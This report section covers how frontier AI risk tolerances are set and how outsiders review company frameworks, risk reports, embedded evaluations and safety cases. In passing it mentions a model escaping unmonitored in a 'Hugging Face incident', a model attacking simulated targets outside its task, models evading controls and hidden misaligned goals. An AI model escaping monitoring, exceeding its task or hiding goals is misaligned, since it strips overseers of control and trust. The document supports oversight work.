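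### Who may set a tolerance

No calculation can determine how much risk is acceptable. Regulators in other industries have looked at the risks people accept in daily life, copied one another's figures, or compared costs with benefits. Maritime regulators used aviation companies' revenue to measure the benefits that justify a given risk of death, then applied the same ratio to ships. This would be difficult with AI, because revenue does not reflect the value of a scientific discovery or the harm from widespread disinformation.

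Even legitimate authorities set very different limits. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits on the yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people. A British body accepted 1 in a million for the transport of dangerous substances, while a Swiss agency's limit for fixed installations and tunnels was 1 in 100 billion, 100,000 times stricter. Both limits can serve as criteria because the bodies that set them have the authority to do so.

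No such body exists for frontier AI. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) objects that AI technologists are trying to set risk tolerances themselves, without democratic deliberation. Koessler and colleagues agree that regulators should ultimately choose the figures, as do Campos and colleagues. Raman and colleagues cite a survey in which 51 to 78 percent of AI experts thought third parties should set thresholds for intolerable risk. A national regulator would have a better claim to set the figures than a company, but people in other countries would bear some of the risk without having a say.

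Developers make these choices every time they release a model, so the problem of authority remains even if they refuse to name a tolerance. Campos and colleagues propose that, until regulators act, developers publish their own tolerances after consulting the public, and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. These steps would not make a company's tolerance legitimate, but they would give legislators a specific figure that they could reject.

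### Applying the five tests

A risk tolerance would be easy to fix in advance, because it can be stated in one sentence that does not depend on any particular model. The method of estimating risk would also have to be fixed, including the baseline, the list of scenarios and the rule for combining experts' opinions. Otherwise a company could keep its promised limit but change how it calculates the risk.

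Outsiders could check a published estimate line by line, as they now can with Murray's cyber model. But for the most dangerous scenarios, some of the best evidence would be government intelligence or details that could help an attacker. Reviewers without access to that evidence would have to take important inputs on trust.

Reviewers would often disagree, and even the hundredfold gap in the example requires only a tenfold difference on each of two inputs. But they could see which inputs they disagreed about, whereas two people arguing over the word "significant" may not discover that one expects 2 attempts a year and the other 20. If every plausible estimate falls on the same side of the limit, reviewers can also agree on whether the risk exceeds it without agreeing on the size of the risk.

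A numerical risk tolerance is more closely linked to harm than the other proposed measures, because it specifies how bad an outcome is and how likely it is allowed to be. It would also let a regulator compare different dangers on one scale, for instance by setting the same limit for cyberattacks and biological attacks that would kill equal numbers of people.

The right response to an estimate above the limit depends on how far people trust the estimate. Campos and colleagues would halt development until the safeguards were good enough. Koessler and colleagues would, for now, let the result inform the decision without determining it. Under their approach, exceeding the limit might oblige the company to commission further tests from outside evaluators, or to notify its board or a regulator, which could have the power to veto the release.

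## What have outside reviewers been able to check?

Outside reviewers have tried to check the text of a company's published framework, whether the company followed it, the test results, and the conclusion that the remaining risk is acceptable. Anyone can read the text, but the other checks usually need information that only the company can provide.

### Scoring the published text

SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed review of the frameworks' texts. It scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is that the framework states, in words or numbers, the maximum risk the company will accept in each area. A framework scored 0 percent on a criterion it did not mention, 25 percent if it addressed the criterion partially,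 50 percent if moderately, and up to 100 percent. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider".

The median score was 18 percent. Anthropic scored 34 percent, OpenAI 33 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51 percent, so most could improve a great deal by copying their rivals. Copying would help least with risk analysis, which includes setting tolerances and thresholds, where the best practices combined would score only 28 percent.

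Two researchers did the initial scoring, each covering different criteria. Two others then reviewed all the scores, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. Because the team settled the scores through discussion, they don't show how often separate scorers would have agreed without it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the line between a partial and a moderate answer is not always clear. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, raising 16 of them from 25 to 50 percent would add about 6 points to a company's total (16 × 25 ÷ 65). That would lift a company from the median to third place, level with the Emirati company G42, whose framework SaferAI had helped to write.

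Rankings by other groups differ. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent, while Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, at 21 percent. But this is weak evidence that they disagree, because AI Lab Watch also considered what companies do beyond their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues gave credit for having a commitment, regardless of its quality, so a company could score well on a threshold set far too high.

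The Future of Life Institute looked at how companies justified their 2025 thresholds and found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had explained how it defined its thresholds or clearly linked them to particular tests. Anthropic did keep a list of specific weapons-related abilities that would call for stronger safeguards, but shared it only with selected organisations.

xAI's thresholds were much easier to check. Its models had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and be dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A tester with the questions could apply both limits without interpreting a word like "significant". But the institute found that xAI had not tied the figures to any threat scenario or specific safeguard. A model that lied 49 percent of the time would have passed.

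### Checking whether a company kept its promises

Outsiders can sometimes spot a broken promise from public documents alone. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, a document describing a model's tests and limits. A draft of the framework also set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, but the final framework, published in August 2025, omitted them.

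Most promises concern what happens inside the company. Anthropic plans to commission a third-party review of its compliance about once a year, but the review covers the policy's main procedures rather than "substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that the chief executive had approved a risk report and sent it to the board without considering whether the report deserved approval. Anthropic does not promise in the policy to publish the findings.

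### Testing the models

Outside reviewers have most often been able to test the models. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside assessors early versions and final release candidates of its o3 model. It listed the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs among the organisations it worked with. According to OpenAI, outside teams use their own methods, and their results supplement its own tests under its *Preparedness Framework*.

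These tests have produced evidence that a company's own tests did not. US government testers saw GPT-5.3-Codex still making progress after tens of hours, and British government testers saw Astra attack simulated targets outside its task. But OpenAI decided what both sets of results meant for its thresholds.

An outside test can address almost the same question as a threshold without verifying whether the threshold has been met. Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) examined whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. Anthropic's threshold for automated research uses almost the same words. But METR did not intend its work to verify compliance with any threshold, and it had only ten business days of access for its capability tests, which consisted of five tasks. Anthropic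 could edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text.

Testing a finished model may also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so a test just before release could not have caught it. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, for example on whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model, and a tester who sees only the model cannot assess those risks.

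### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has come closest to checking a company's conclusion about risk. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months arguing that the dangers from its current models are acceptable, and METR has reviewed several of these reports or parts of them. METR takes no payment for this work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although developers give it free access to their models.

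The first review, by METR (2025), covered Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low but not negligible. It gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what the public version left out.

In March 2026, METR reviewed two versions of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March (METR, 2026). METR thought the later version presented most of the evidence clearly but found weak reasoning in several places. It disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how likely the company's alignment assessment was to detect a misaligned model.

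Such a disagreement can make a large difference to the estimated risk. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance, before testing, that a model has harmful hidden goals, and that the tests never raise a false alarm. The chance that remains after a model passes depends on how often the tests detect such goals:

- 90 percent detection: 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.90) ≈ 1.1 percent
- 50 percent detection: 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.90) ≈ 5.3 percent

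Two reviewers who see the same clean result could therefore differ almost fivefold about the remaining risk.

METR was more critical in May. Anthropic's February report had argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR did not think Anthropic had adequately supported this conclusion. METR could reject the argument without showing that the risk was high, because a poorly supported conclusion can still be true.

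Anthropic changed its reports alongside METR's March and May reviews. METR published two versions of each review and expected Anthropic to update its public reports to match the later drafts or changes METR had seen. The changes affected the case for Anthropic's decisions, but METR did not describe any change to the decisions themselves.

Anthropic's next report, in August 2026, covered its models as of 15 July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed one section of it in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, with only the company's internal version of the report to work from. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but neither blocked nor redacted it. The reviewers made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments but did not change their conclusions.

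For the section on automated research, METR had far more evidence, including extensive private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but says the models might plausibly have crossed an early-warning threshold by then. The two therefore agreed about the risk but not about the threshold. An early warning should come while the risk is still low, so this is not necessarily a fault in the threshold. But the threshold is useful only if the company recognises that it has been crossed.

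The public could not fully check METR's reasoning. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers advance faster. METR could say that the redactions affected important evidence, and it published a list of what it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore knew roughly what was missing but had to trust METR's judgement of that evidence.

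The review appeared 113 days after the date the report covered. The time horizons METR measures had recently been doubling about every four months, so Anthropic could have had considerably more capable models by the time the public learned that the July models might have crossed a threshold.

### When Anthropic must seek a review

Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only if a risk report covers "highly capable" models and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. A report is significantly redacted if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can decide that a report is significantly redacted.

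If Anthropic concluded that a model was just below the threshold, it could redact most of its evidence without having to seek a review, and the public could not check that conclusion. The requirement is therefore weakest in close cases, where an outside opinion would be most useful, because whether it applies depends on the company's own answer to the disputed question. In practice, Anthropic has done more than this requires. METR reviewed the February report even though Anthropic had concluded that Opus 4.6 was below the automated-research threshold in force at the time.

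The trust can also request a review of any report. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not done so for the August report, and thinks it should at least do so next time.

When a full review takes place, its terms are fairly strong. Reviewers must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in Anthropic, and they receive the report with only legally necessary redactions. They assess the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions in the public version, and can publish criticism of the report or Anthropic's conduct as long as they do not reveal confidential information.

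Anthropic's commitments on the timing of outside review are weaker. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a risk report before sending it to the board and the trust. Anthropic shares it with outside reviewers within a week of that and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. It hopes reviews will be complete before the board and trust consider a report, and may require this later. But the policy does not require Anthropic to follow a reviewer's recommendations or delay a release while waiting for them.

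### Reviewers inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised evaluators much deeper access in September 2026. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic wanted outsiders to understand its systems as well as the company itself did, without publishing sensitive information. It was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) gives further details of METR's access.

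OpenAI began a pilot with four organisations in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's part, investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had taken part in an earlier, broader exercise, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
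|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Six people from METR | Six people from Apollo Research, for four months | METR, early in 2026 |
| Access | Internal tools and systems, nearly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Its most capable internal model, the model's raw reasoning and private information about its use |
| Publication | Anthropic can redact private information but cannot veto the risk analysis | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Google approved which private information METR could disclose |

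OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the company's pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations and the questions they would study, but also thought the terms fell short of Altman's pledge.

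Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer said that a monitor had been switched off for a week, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or other evidence, such as the monitor's logs, before publishing that. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions.

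The other assessments have different purposes. METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including behaviour that the company's own tests missed. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers so they can make improvements. Goodfire's work could make the models safer, but it gives outsiders less help in judging the company's decisions.

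By December, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed about how much the pilot covered. Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. If Meinke is right, Apollo would have little evidence on two of its planned questions, which concern models' behaviour in evaluations and during use inside the company.

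Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is sensible for a security flaw that an attacker could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding that a model has crossed a threshold, because the public would learn of it only after the company had acted.

Google DeepMind's framework links its capability levels to safety cases and internal governance reviews. But *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* observes that the public may be unable to inspect the evaluations behind developers' decisions. METR's exercise gave outsiders some of that evidence for early 2026, but it examined the companies' overall risks and was not tied to particular releases.

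### Levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit's findings deserve. The levels would help readers tell a ten-day test from months of work inside a company. At the lowest level, AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess particular systems. AAL-1 was the best existing practice in January 2026, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for all frontier developers.

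At AAL-2, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and consider the risks from the organisation as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Their examples of useful evidence include training processes, decision records and staff interviews. METR's access at Anthropic is closer to that level than to a conventional pre-release test.

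The two highest levels are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. This would be very difficult with a frontier developer, because auditors would have to be confident that they had found every significant model and training run and that nobody had altered the records.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the conditions under which their conclusions hold, and to withdraw those conclusions automatically when the conditions change, because a company can change a model or its safeguards within days. They propose limits on staff moving between auditors and developers, rules to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and a body to oversee the auditors themselves.

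An assurance level measures confidence in the auditor's findings, not how safe the company is, so an AAL-4 audit could establish beyond serious doubt that a company's safeguards were poor.

### Would more access be enough?

Supporters of deeper access can point out that many disputes are at least partly factual. With access to the logs, a reviewer can check whether a company monitors all its internal use, whether it tested the same version it released, and how often a model evaded the company's controls. A developer can't settle these questions by choosing a favourable definition. The Hugging Face incident showed why such questions matter, since OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped.

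Access helps much less when the standard is unclear. Even with private evidence about Anthropic's research, METR remained very uncertain, and no company record could show how fast that research would have gone without AI. Brundage and colleagues define an audit partly as a comparison with "relevant standards", such as a company's own policies, the law and industry best practice. Auditors can report that those standards are vague, but access does not give them the authority to choose better ones.

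The second view is therefore more convincing for thresholds that depend on words such as "significantly" or on an imagined world without AI, and the first for safeguards, where the evidence exists but outsiders have not seen it. Better access could still help people write clearer thresholds, because a reviewer who knows how a company measures progress can propose a definition that others could apply.

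Companies could test whether a threshold is clearly defined by giving two independent teams the same evidence. Each team would record whether it thought the threshold had been crossed, and why, before seeing the other's answer. If they disagreed because one team had missed some data, more time or access might help. If they agreed on the data but interpreted the threshold differently, the company would need to rewrite the definition.

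### Testing an argument instead of a number

Safety cases, or structured safety arguments, are another way to organise a review. Developers in other safety-critical industries have long used them, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). The developer states its conclusion, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. The reviewer then looks for a claim that fails.

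Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) already has much of this structure. Its argument about misaligned models contains eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that the company has considered enough threats. A reviewer who rejects one claim can check whether the others still support the conclusion.

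The claims may also be less independent than they look. For example, Anthropic claims that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, based partly on its experience with earlier models and partly on its assessment of the current ones. But if its tests consistently miss a certain kind of misalignment, the earlier models would also have seemed safe, and both pieces of evidence would be misleading for the same reason.

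In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines that call for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news article, summarises them. The documentation should cover how the company trains the model to behave as intended, contains it, and monitors its actions. OpenAI regards full safety cases as a goal it is still working towards. If staff do not acknowledge a high-priority alert in time, the affected training should pause automatically.

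Someone from another team then looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissenting report with an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors should have enough access to verify the case, and OpenAI should have a plan for pausing all affected training if a new discovery, such as a security flaw, invalidates the case.

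People paid to build a safety case may not look hard for evidence against it, and the dissenting report is a good answer to that weakness. But the report's author still works for OpenAI, and the company's own leaders hold the vetoes. An auditor who finds a serious flaw can report it but cannot stop the run.

Safety cases also do not remove the need to define acceptable risk. A nuclear plant operator can argue that its reactor meets a core-damage benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per year, whereas an AI developer has to argue that its model meets the developer's own idea of "acceptably safe". A reviewer can reject a bad argument without settling how much risk is tolerable, as METR did in May, but has to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough before approving a good one.
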